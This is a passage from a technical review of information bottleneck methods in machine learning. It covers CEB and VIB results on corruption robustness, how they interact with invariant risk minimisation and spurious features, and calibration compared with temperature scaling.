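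Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the standard score for ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error (mCE), compares the network with an early image classifier called AlexNet. For each corruption, one adds up the network's error rates E at the five strengths and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios:

mCE = (1/15) Σ over corruptions c of [ Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s) ]

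If a network mislabels 40% of the foggy pictures and AlexNet mislabels 80%, fog contributes a ratio of 50% to the mCE. The mCE therefore differs from the share of pictures that the network mislabels. A double-width ResNet-152, one of the ordinary networks, had an mCE of 64.8% but mislabelled 51.3% of the corrupted pictures.

Six of the 86 networks had ordinary training, and each had CEB counterparts at ten values of ρ. Another 20 used CEB with the consistent classifier. The table pairs each ordinary network with the CEB counterpart that was most accurate on unaltered pictures. All figures are errors in per cent, with the ordinary network first and CEB second:

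| Network | Unaltered pictures | mCE | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 24.0 → 22.8 | 81.2 → 77.7 | 96.8 → 94.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 → 21.9 | 72.2 → 70.4 | 93.3 → 92.2 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 21.8 → 20.2 | 69.7 → 65.7 | 90.5 → 88.8 |
| ResNet-152, no augmentation | 22.4 → 21.6 | 76.9 → 71.9 | 93.4 → 91.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.7 → 19.9 | 64.6 → 62.9 | 87.9 → 87.6 |
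| ResNet-152, double width | 20.7 → 19.3 | 64.8 → 60.4 | 86.2 → 83.7 |

CEB had the lower error in all 18 comparisons and reduced the mCE by 1.7 to 5.0 points. Augmenting the training pictures with AutoAugment reduced it much more, by 9.0 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 12.3 for the ordinary ResNet-152. Moving from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-152 reduced it by 4.3 points without augmentation and 7.6 with it. Doubling the width reduced it by 2.5 points for ResNet-50 but did not help ResNet-152. CEB therefore helped about as much as a moderate increase in network size, and it added to the gains from augmentation and size. All of these networks did poorly on ImageNet-A, where even the best CEB network misclassified more than four in five pictures.

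The CEB networks also made fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures, so they may have been better classifiers and not especially robust to corruption. For the double-width ResNet-152, CEB cut the error by about 7% in relative terms on both unaltered and corrupted pictures. For the standard ResNet-50 with augmentation, both reductions were about 3%. The ordinary double-width ResNet-50 had nearly the same error on unaltered pictures as the CEB version of that standard ResNet-50 (21.8% against 21.9%) and a slightly better mCE (69.7% against 70.4%).

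Augmentation did improve robustness to corruption beyond its effect on accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ordinary ResNet-152 without augmentation and the ordinary ResNet-50 with it were about equally accurate on unaltered pictures, but the ResNet-152 had an mCE of 76.9% and the ResNet-50 had one of 72.2%. The best evidence for a similar effect of CEB comes from ResNet-152 without augmentation, where CEB reduced the error by a relative 4% on unaltered pictures and 6% on corrupted ones. The error fell most for the three kinds of pixel noise and for pixelation. Under impulse noise, which resets scattered pixels, it fell from 72.2% to 63.0%, while under defocus blur it stayed at about 61%.

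CEB also had ten chances to produce a good network, while ordinary training had only one, which gives CEB a small advantage in every row. Comparing two CEB networks avoids this problem. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, Fischer and Alemi measured an mCE of 61.2% at ρ = 5 and 52.0% at ρ = 0. Both networks were trained with noise in the code, which suggests that the difference comes from the compression penalty itself. The difference is large, but it comes from only one network at each setting.

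### Compression without labels

In *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021), Lee, Arnab, Fischer and two colleagues added CEB to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. They started from two existing methods, SimCLR and BYOL, which both create two "views" of each picture through random changes such as cropping it and altering its colours. SimCLR trains the network to give the two views similar codes and to give different pictures different codes. BYOL trains the network to predict, from one view, the code that a slowly updated copy of itself gives to the other. Afterwards, the experimenters freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features, using labels.

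Lee and colleagues apply CEB with the second view in place of the label Y. The residual information I(X;Z|Y) is then whatever the code retains about one view that the other view doesn't reveal, such as the exact position of the crop. This is much milder compression than Fischer's original criterion requires. A code that had to predict only "dog" would drop the dog's pose and the room behind it, but here the code may keep both because they usually appear in both views.

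They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on seven shifted collections that share its labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Test set | What is different | SimCLR | SimCLR with CEB | BYOL | BYOL with CEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-v2 | Newly collected photographs | 57.7 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
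| ImageNet-C | Corruptions | 35.0 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Image style | 18.3 | 19.6 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint and background | 18.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames | 63.8 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| YouTube-BB | Video frames | 57.3 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| ImageNet-A | Naturally hard photographs | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

CEB improved accuracy on every collection, usually by one to three points, and most of these gains were larger than its gain on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

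Lee and colleagues used shorter SimCLR runs to separate the effect of CEB's noise from that of its penalty. With neither, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 32.9%. Noise alone raised it to 35.8%, and adding the full penalty (a weight of 1 on the residual information, equivalent to ρ = 0) raised it to 36.7%, so about three quarters of the gain came from the noise. On ObjectNet, noise accounted for 0.9 of the 1.6 points gained. On YouTube-BB, it accounted for almost none of the gain, but accuracy there rose from 58.4% to 60.4% with a penalty weight of 1 and then fell to 57.9% at 1.5, so chance may have played a part. Training collapsed at a weight of 2.

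Lee and colleagues offer a second explanation for the robustness, based on smoothness. The SimCLR version of the penalty pulls the code distributions of the two views together. They show that the KL divergence between these distributions, divided by the squared distance between the views, is a lower bound on the square of the encoder's Lipschitz constant. They acknowledge that reducing this bound doesn't guarantee a smaller constant. Still, the two views give the network examples of changes that shouldn't matter, which a label alone can't do. Those examples may contribute as much to the method's success as the number of bits removed. In addition, the final classifier uses an earlier, noiseless layer, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the information available to it.

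### When a misleading feature predicts the label

If most of the cows in a training set stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, a network may learn to tell them apart by the ground, and then mislabel even a perfectly clear photograph of a cow on a beach.

The coloured shapes show what a bottleneck does in such a case. Suppose the labels "circle" and "square" are equally common, but the labellers are careless, so the shape agrees with the training label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with it 85% of the time, with red going with "circle" and blue with "square". For a given label, the errors of shape and colour are independent. The information that each feature gives about the label is

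shape: 1 − H(0.75) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

colour: 1 − H(0.85) = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Now suppose that after training, colour stops having anything to do with the label. The four obvious codes compare as follows:

| What the code records | Bits about the picture | Bits about the training label | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after |
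|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 1.91 | 0.49 | 85% | 50% |
| Colour only | 1 | 0.39 | 85% | 50% |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.19 | 75% | 75% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Shape and colour each take one bit to encode, but colour gives about twice as much information about the label. Among these four codes, the bottleneck therefore never keeps shape alone. It keeps both features when β is below 0.11, only colour when β is between 0.11 and 0.39, and neither when β is above 0.39.

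The network that keeps both features also drops to 50%, so compression isn't the original cause of the failure. Its classifier always follows colour when shape and colour disagree, because colour is right more often in the training data. But its code still contains the shape, so retraining the last layer on new examples could bring its accuracy back up to 75%. That wouldn't work for the colour-only code, which no longer contains the shape.

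The MNI criterion can't solve this problem either. Fischer's necessity condition refers to the training distribution, where all 0.49 bits count as information about the label, so it requires the network to keep colour. The network can't learn from a single set of pictures and labels that colour will stop predicting the label and shape won't.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Data from several sources can reveal it. Suppose the training pictures come from two places. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same everywhere. It trains a representation Φ and a final classifier w together:

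minimise the average over sources e of Rₑ(w, Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every source

where Rₑ is the average loss in source e. A representation of colour fails the condition. The best classifier would predict "circle" for a red picture with 90% confidence in the first place and 80% in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. A representation of shape passes, because 75% is the right confidence everywhere.

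This condition is too hard to check exactly for a neural network, so the practical version of IRM multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared gradient of each source's loss with respect to w. If a colour classifier always has a confidence of 85%, its score is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 for the first source and +0.087 for the second. Higher confidence would reduce the loss on the first source, and lower confidence would reduce it on the second. Ordinary training adds the two gradients, which cancel, so it leaves the confidence unchanged. IRM adds their squares, which don't cancel, so it penalises the colour classifier. A shape classifier with a confidence of 75% has a gradient of zero for both sources and receives no penalty.

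### What a bottleneck adds to invariance

IRM can still fail when the shape determines the label exactly, as Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain. Let shape and colour each be +1 or −1, let the label equal the shape, and let colour match it most of the time. Consider a classifier that uses the sign of

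shape + 0.5 × colour

A classifier that adds the shape to half the colour makes no mistakes in any source, because the shape always outweighs the colour. No other classifier can make fewer errors, so this one meets the invariance condition when the loss counts mistakes, and adding more sources doesn't help. But it still depends on colour, so if a new picture has a shape of +1 and a much more intense colour of −3, the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the label is wrong.

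An information penalty removes this dependence. If colour matches shape 90% of the time, the sum takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. A classifier that uses only shape has two possible outputs and an entropy of 1 bit. A classifier that uses only colour also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it makes mistakes. Among classifiers that make no mistakes, the one that ignores colour therefore has the lowest entropy.

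In the example with careless labellers, the same penalty favours colour, because colour has information about the label that shape lacks. So the information penalty works when the stable features contain all the information in the picture about the label, and invariance is necessary when they don't. Ahuja and colleagues believe that most human-labelled datasets are of the first kind, since people label the animal and not the ground. But because a user can't always be sure which kind a dataset is, they recommend using both the penalty and invariance.

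Their theorems are about linear models, and they require quite strong assumptions:

- For classification with fully informative stable features, the stable features must be bounded, separate the two classes with a gap, and take no values after the change that never occurred in training. If new values can occur, no algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere.
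- The misleading features must equal a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded noise. Under these conditions the information penalty succeeds with or without IRM, even if the misleading features take new values. Ordinary training and IRM alone both fail.
- For regression (predicting a number) with stable features that are only partly informative, IRM succeeds with or without the information penalty. The penalty without IRM fails. The proof requires more than twice as many sources as the input has dimensions, which for a raw 784-pixel picture would be at least 1,569 sources.

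They also prove that the penalty can speed up training. In the two-feature example, ordinary gradient descent eventually stops relying on colour, but very slowly. For one choice of settings, training with the information penalty reduces the weight on colour to 0.1% of the weight on shape. After the same amount of time, ordinary training still leaves it at 9% or more.

In their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues replaced entropy with the variance of the network's features or outputs, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. This is a rough substitute, since scaling down a noiseless code lowers its variance without removing any information.

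They tested the methods on four image datasets. In the first version of coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour, which matches in 100% of the pictures from one source and 90% from the other, and is random in the test. The second version resembles the careless-labeller example. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, 25% of the labels are wrong, and colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with one location held out for testing. In the COCO experiment, objects appear on coloured backgrounds, and the colours change in the test. Accuracy is in per cent:

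| Dataset | Ordinary training | Information penalty | IRM | IRM with information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, correct labels | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured MNIST, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO on coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results mostly agree with the theory. The information penalty helped on the three datasets where the object itself should determine the label, and IRM was necessary where the labels were noisy. On noisy labels, the penalty alone gave 50.2% accuracy, which is no better than guessing between two classes, so the network had probably stopped using colour without learning to use shape. On correct labels, the 71.8% accuracy is still far below the 99.0% of a network trained on randomly coloured digits. The Terra Incognita averages come from only three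 runs and vary by several points.

The results with noisy labels also depended on data that a real user wouldn't have. The experimenters chose the penalty strengths using 5% of the data with colours reversed as in the test. When they used data from the training sources instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. The results with correct labels didn't depend on having the reversed-colour data.

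Combining the two penalties is safest in theory but wasn't always best in practice. On a synthetic version of the cow-and-camel problem with six sources, the error was 2% with the information penalty alone and 43% with both penalties. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help, at least on COCO, where they didn't tune the penalties.

### The case for redundant features

In the cow-and-camel problem, compression helps because the background is redundant once the network has identified the animal. But if every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a bottleneck could equally keep the background and drop the animal, as with the red circles and blue squares. *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow* describes the same danger in ordinary training, where a network may learn only some of several correlated features, which matters if the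 test set depends on the others.

Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that a network should keep such features. They don't use mutual information to measure a representation's quality, because the raw picture already has as much of it as any representation could, in a form that a simple classifier can't use. They call a feature redundant if adding it to the others doesn't lower the loss of the best linear classifier. Whether a feature is redundant depends on the data, so one that is redundant in training may be essential when the data change, and they conclude that "premature feature selection is not a smart way to prepare for distribution changes."

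An experiment with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, supports their argument. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and one without, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise the different classes of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained the networks on CIFAR-100 and tested the features on CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only three points. The experiment shows that a restriction can improve ordinary test accuracy and still remove features that a new task needs, although weight decay isn't an information bottleneck.

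Their main experiment compared different ways of making a network's representation larger. They trained each version on ImageNet and then trained linear classifiers on its features for other collections, including iNaturalist. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 | 90.6 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 | 92.1 |
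| Four ResNet-50s, trained together | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 93.1 |

The separately trained networks differed only in their random seeds. Combining their features gave about the same accuracy as the very wide network on ImageNet, but nearly eight points higher accuracy on iNaturalist. The separate runs must therefore have learned different features that mattered little for ImageNet. When the same four networks were trained together as one, much of this benefit disappeared, and in some cases one of them accounted for nearly all of the performance. In another experiment, features saved at five different times during a single training run did almost as well as features from five separate runs, which suggests that networks learn useful features and later lose them during training.

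These tests mostly involve new labels, which is different from staying accurate on the old ones. Zhang and Bottou also tested a case where the labels stay the same, in which the network has to recognise tumours in pictures of tissue. They trained on pictures from three hospitals and tested on pictures from another. With the features of one ordinary network, accuracy was 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. With the joined features of five networks it was 75.0%, and with twenty it was 76.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Adding a penalty to encourage invariance across hospitals made almost no difference once the features were rich. Part of the improvement may come from averaging out variation between runs, as in any ensemble, rather than from redundant features.

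Xie and Li (2024), in *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features*, try to get a similar benefit from one network. Their method trains it in three stages:

1. Learn a first set of features with the VIB loss.
2. Find the parts of each input that most affect the loss, and erase them. For pictures, these are 5% of the small square patches.
3. Train a second set of features alongside the first, with a penalty on any information that the second set takes from the erased parts.

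The second set must therefore contain other evidence for the label. With only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the method classified 52.8% of test images correctly, compared with 49.9% for VIB and 48.9% for an ordinary network. With all 50,000 training images, the three performed almost equally well. Xie and Li also measured which pixels most affected each network's loss. VIB depended on the fewest pixels, and their own method depended on the widest spread of them. These image tests involved scarce data but no shift in the data, although the method also transferred better than VIB between collections of written reviews.

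Xie and Li still use some compression, applying a weak VIB penalty to both sets of features. Removing that penalty made little consistent difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10, which went from 52.8% to 52.1% with 1,000 pictures and from 42.1% to 42.7% with 500. Removing the penalty that pushes the second set towards new evidence lowered accuracy more, by about 1.7 points with 1,000 pictures.

In *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a limit on information treats weak but useful features much as it treats noise, because both cause small variations in the input and VIB penalizes them equally. Their method trains one encoder for useful features and a second for everything else. A third network is trained to distinguish matching pairs of codes, which come from the same input, from shuffled pairs. The encoders are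 trained to make the two kinds of pairs indistinguishable, which forces the two codes to be independent. A later stage searches the "noise" code for useful features that the first stage discarded by mistake.

They applied it to predicting the strength of cement from its recipe and age. They had 60 existing recipes for training and validation, and carried out nine new experiments for the test. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average:

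| Method | R² on the new experiments |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −1.559 |
| VIB | 0.617 |
| Information retention (Xie and Li) | 0.795 |
| Adversarial separation | 0.897 |

Nine test points are too few to rank the last three methods reliably, but it is much clearer that the ordinary network failed. It fitted its training recipes perfectly and then did worse than a constant guess, so VIB's compression helped greatly even though it may have removed something useful. The two more successful methods both include VIB penalties and add a way to recover what those penalties remove.

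The advantage of adversarial separation also depended on the amount of data. On a public dataset of concrete strengths, it reached an R² of 0.526 with 30 training samples, compared with 0.270 for VIB and 0.207 for an ordinary network. With 500 samples, the ordinary network did best, at 0.886, compared with 0.829 for adversarial separation. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, adversarial separation classified 51.9% correctly, more than VIB's 48.4% but less than the 54.2% of Xie and Li's method.

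## Calibration

Fischer's theory doesn't explain why excess information would cause miscalibration. But ordinary training tends to make networks overconfident, for well-understood reasons, and a bottleneck could plausibly counter this tendency.

### How a network becomes overconfident

Once a network labels all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and the network always scores its chosen class s points above the other. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its loss on a picture it labels correctly is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which keeps falling as s grows. The network can raise s just by increasing the size of its last layer's weights.

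Now suppose that the network is right about every training picture but only 90% of new pictures. When s goes from 2.2 to 6, its confidence rises from 90% to 99.75% and its training loss falls from 0.105 to 0.002. On new pictures the loss nearly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.60, because each mistake adds much more to it. Accuracy on new pictures stays at 90%, so an experimenter who looks only at test accuracy won't notice that the loss has risen.

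Guo and colleagues saw something similar in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so its predicted probabilities were getting worse even as it labelled more images correctly. They also found that calibration error grew with network depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay, though they don't claim these relationships are causal.

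### How a bottleneck could limit confidence

A VIB penalty grows as the classes move apart. In the earlier example with codes centred on −3 and 3, the rate is 4.5 nats if the shared distribution is a standard Gaussian. Moving the centres to −4 and 4 would raise it to 8 nats, which adds 0.035 to the loss at β = 0.01. The best classifier already has a cross-entropy of about 0.01 or less at −3 and 3, so the extra confidence can't offset this increase, and training stops moving the classes apart.

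CEB limits confidence less directly. It penalises a picture's code for moving far beyond its class mean, but it doesn't penalise the class means for moving apart, and the codes can move with them.

The noise in the code can also lower confidence if the network averages its predictions over many draws. With centres at −3 and 3, a noiseless code at 0.5 gives the second class a probability of 95%. Noise of variance 1 pushes that code below zero in about 31% of draws, and the averaged probability falls to about 68%. For a code at 3, the averaged probability is still about 99.8%, so averaging mostly affects pictures near the boundary, where mistakes are more likely. Alemi and colleagues compare this averaging to an ensemble of classifiers, since ensembles of whole networks tend to be well calibrated. Fischer and Alemi's CEB networks drop the noise at test time, so they can't benefit from averaging.

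This mechanism still needs to be tested, and it could go wrong. The penalty and the averaging both lower the network's confidence, but neither ensures that it matches the network's accuracy.

### The Fashion-MNIST diagrams

Alemi and colleagues ran the first test in the 2018 study that introduced the rate as a detection score. They sorted test predictions into 20 bins and drew reliability diagrams for a VIB network and an ordinary one. The ordinary network was overconfident and the VIB network was better calibrated, with almost the same accuracy. The two networks also had different final classifiers, so the bottleneck wasn't the only difference between them.

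Fischer made a cleaner comparison in 2020, using the same encoder and training settings for every network. He plotted the calibration of four networks after 2,000, 20,000 and 40,000 training steps. All four started out underconfident and became overconfident, as one would expect if training keeps rewarding higher confidence. The CEB and VIB networks at ρ = 0 were almost perfectly calibrated after 20,000 steps and only slightly overconfident after 40,000. A VIB network at ρ = 2 became nearly as overconfident as the ordinary network, and Fischer reports the same for CEB at ρ = 2.

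These curves fit the hypothesis better than his detection results do. The two networks at ρ = 0 retained about the same amount of information and were about equally well calibrated, while weaker compression gave worse calibration. But the benefit was almost gone by ρ = 2, and on ImageNet the most accurate CEB networks had ρ between 2 and 6. If ImageNet networks behave like these small ones, the best compression for accuracy is too weak to help much with calibration.

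Both studies used only Fashion-MNIST and judged calibration from diagrams without reporting an ECE. Their ordinary networks had no weight decay or other regularisation, which makes overconfidence more likely and an advantage for the bottleneck easier to obtain. Stopping training early might also have improved these networks' calibration, since Fischer's ordinary network went from underconfident to overconfident during training.

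### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for overconfidence leaves the trained network alone and divides its class scores by a number T, the temperature:

probability of class i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(s_c / T)

where the sum runs over all classes c. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The experimenter chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on some held-out pictures. In the two-class example, T = 2.7 turns a score difference of 6 back into 2.2, and the confidence returns to 90%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither do the predicted labels. (The temperature of 100 in the detection experiments had a different purpose, and would leave a classifier severely underconfident.)

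Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. It is the fair baseline for a bottleneck because it fits only one number and needs no retraining, while VIB and CEB usually require training a new network for each compression strength. It can also correct the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in newer image classifiers.

Temperature scaling is also relevant to the hypothesis because it doesn't change how much information the network retains. It divides every score by the same number, which is reversible, and leaves the representation unchanged. If calibration error still falls to almost nothing, then excess information in the representation can't by itself make a network miscalibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its output probabilities, from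 a suitable set, would lower its test loss. How much the model retains about its inputs is not part of this condition.

Scaling by a single temperature can't fix all miscalibration, though. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge point out that modified training methods often outperform temperature scaling. Training with a bottleneck might be one of those methods, but that has to be measured.

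### Bottlenecks compared with temperature scaling

Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, made this comparison on four image datasets and one set of heart recordings. They set aside part of each test set, usually 1,000 examples, to fit the temperature and to choose the best of 15 values of β for VIB. The VIB networks averaged their predictions over 30 noisy codes. The table gives the ECE in per cent, where lower is better:

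| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Heart recordings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.20 | 8.72 | 10.66 | 7.06 | 2.56 | 6.04 |
| Ordinary with temperature scaling | 0.46 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 1.44 | 3.20 | 1.62 |
| VIB | 0.58 | 2.36 | 2.58 | 2.25 | 0.82 | 1.72 |
| Flexible VIB, β = 0 | 0.28 | 5.36 | 9.29 | 2.09 | 5.11 | 4.43 |
| Flexible VIB, fitted β | 0.29 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.02 |

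VIB removed most of the ordinary network's calibration error and had about the same accuracy. These scores confirm the pattern in the diagrams and extend it to other datasets. But temperature scaling did better than VIB on all four image datasets, even though Kudo and colleagues chose VIB's β by its ECE and the temperature only by its cross-entropy. The two methods' averages are close because temperature scaling made calibration worse on the heart recordings. The temperature was fitted to held-out recordings from only three people, so it may not have suited the other patients.

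The flexible version had the best average. It trains an encoder once, without choosing β, by pulling each image's code towards a fixed target for its class. β can then be set to any value between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the code's mean by √(1 − β) and sets the noise variance to β. It also multiplies the classifier's weights by √(1 − β), so the scores are scaled by 1 − β before the noise is added. Raising β therefore has much the same effect as raising a temperature, but also adds some noise.

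Fitting β in this way cut the average ECE from 4.43% to 1.02% without changing the encoder. The code retains less information at the fitted β because its signal is weaker and its noise is stronger. But the improvement could come from the smaller scores, the averaging or the lost information, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. On Fashion-MNIST, the dataset used in the original case for bottlenecks, plain temperature scaling still had the lowest ECE in the table.

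### When compression makes recalibration harder

One could also apply temperature scaling to a trained bottleneck network. Alemi and colleagues mention that this improved their VIB networks too. A fair comparison would scale both networks, and the bottleneck might then lose its advantage or even do worse.

In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. More weight decay lowered the raw ECE up to a point, as Guo and colleagues had found, but it steadily raised the ECE that remained after temperature scaling. The network with the lowest raw ECE was therefore not the best calibrated after temperature scaling.

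To find out where the damage arose, Wang and Zhang froze the trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier to each layer's features. Calibration after temperature scaling improved from the early layers to the middle ones, then became much worse in the last few. Those last layers added little accuracy. In ResNet-18, layer 17 was about as accurate as layer 15 but had a much higher calibration error.

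They attribute the damage to over-compression, because estimates of how much each layer retains about the image suggested a link between stronger compression and worse calibration. To stop the top layers from compressing too far, they freeze them one after another during training. This improved calibration after scaling without much loss of accuracy.

This is indirect evidence against the hypothesis. Weight decay changes much more than the information in a representation, and estimates of that information are rough. Nobody seems to have run the same test on VIB or CEB networks by varying β or ρ and comparing calibration error after temperature scaling.

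### Recent results

There are few newer results, and the most recent come from small networks. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) compared two ways of adding a bottleneck on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs. One was ordinary VIB, trained end to end, and the other trained a classifier normally, froze it, and then trained a small bottleneck on its output probabilities. The experiments used only 5,000 training images per dataset and encoders with three convolutional layers.

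Averaged over eight values of β and ten training runs, the ECE was 0.051 for VIB and 0.086 for the added bottleneck. These averages can mislead because VIB networks collapsed under strong compression. When Tavakoli and Bose trained VIB on all four datasets together, its accuracy was only 12.6% at the largest β. Its ECE was low there only because it was guessing with suitably low confidence.

The results at the weakest compression, β = 0.005, are more informative because VIB's accuracy was within two points of the other method's. VIB's ECE was 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for the other method. Training the encoder itself under the penalty may therefore matter, perhaps because a bottleneck added later receives probabilities that are already overconfident. Tavakoli and Bose don't report an ECE for the ordinary classifier or for one with temperature scaling, so their results can't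 show whether VIB is worth using instead of either.

Results for VIB or CEB on ImageNet or anything larger are hard to find. Researchers have tried other remedies for miscalibration in large language models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that continued fine-tuning for performance brings a model to a point where it can no longer be well calibrated without losing some of that performance. The paper adds a penalty on calibration error rather than on the information the model retains.

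### Calibration after the data change

These scores describe familiar data, and a network that is well calibrated on it can become miscalibrated when conditions change. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. If snow lowers its accuracy to 70% but its confidence stays the same, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. A temperature fitted on clear pictures won't correct this.

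Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, tested whether a bottleneck helps in such cases. They used the method of Ahuja and colleagues, which adds a penalty on the variance of the features to invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They measured the ECE in each environment, including one held out for testing, and then calculated how much it varied between environments. They stopped training early to keep the methods' test accuracies similar. A low variance means consistent calibration:

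| Dataset | What changes | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM with bottleneck | IRM Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 2.21 | 3.61 | 0.17 | 4.37 |
| PACS | Photograph, cartoon, sketch or painting | 19.86 | 23.62 | 22.10 | 16.73 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 17.97 | 65.99 | 5.80 | 6.49 |
| Average | | 13.35 | 31.07 | 9.36 | 9.22 |

Adding the bottleneck to IRM cut the average variance from 31.07 to 9.36 and greatly improved results on two of the three datasets. On PACS, IRM with the bottleneck did slightly worse than ordinary training, but results varied too much between the three training runs for the difference to mean much. Yoshida and Naganuma describe the bottleneck as the most consistent method, but IRM Game, a variant that trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them, had a slightly lower average variance.

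A network that is overconfident by ten points everywhere would have a variance of zero, so consistent calibration can still be poor. But Yoshida and Naganuma found that networks with consistent calibration were usually well calibrated too. They also found that a stronger bottleneck penalty improved both test accuracy and ECE on coloured MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test set.

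They offer two explanations. The first is that the penalty keeps the entropy of the features low, which stops the network from fitting the training labels too closely and becoming overconfident. The second is that it encourages the network to drop features such as colour, whose relation to the label changes between environments. This second explanation is closer to Fischer's hypothesis, and the gain in accuracy on coloured MNIST supports it. On the other datasets, the penalty may simply have kept the scores small, since shrinking the features also lowers their variance.

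## Limiting what the weights retain about the training set

Read literally, Fischer's hypothesis is about what a model retains about its training data, and after training the model retains that information only in its weights. VIB and CEB don't limit this directly. Other methods do, although they were mostly designed to improve accuracy on new data or protect privacy, and robustness to attack was considered later.

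### Two measures of information in the weights

The mutual information I(W;D) between the weights W and the training set D is how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about which training set produced them. W and D are random variables here, as if we drew many training sets from the same source and trained a network on each. I(W;D) is zero if the training algorithm ignores its data, and it equals the entropy of the training set if the algorithm copies the whole set into the weights. Nobody can calculate it for a single large network, because it depends on the weights that every other possible training set would have produced.

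*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) uses a coding length instead, which requires only one training set. In their approach, a weight matters only as far as changing it raises the loss. For example, if a weight of 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1 without raising the loss, it only needs to be recorded roughly.

To calculate the coding length, one chooses a distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and a second distribution Q afterwards. Q is usually centred on the trained weights and is as wide as the task tolerates. The coding length is KL(Q‖P), and the best Q minimises

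training loss averaged over Q + β · KL(Q‖P)

This β weights the coding length of the weights, not the information I(X;Z) in the representation.

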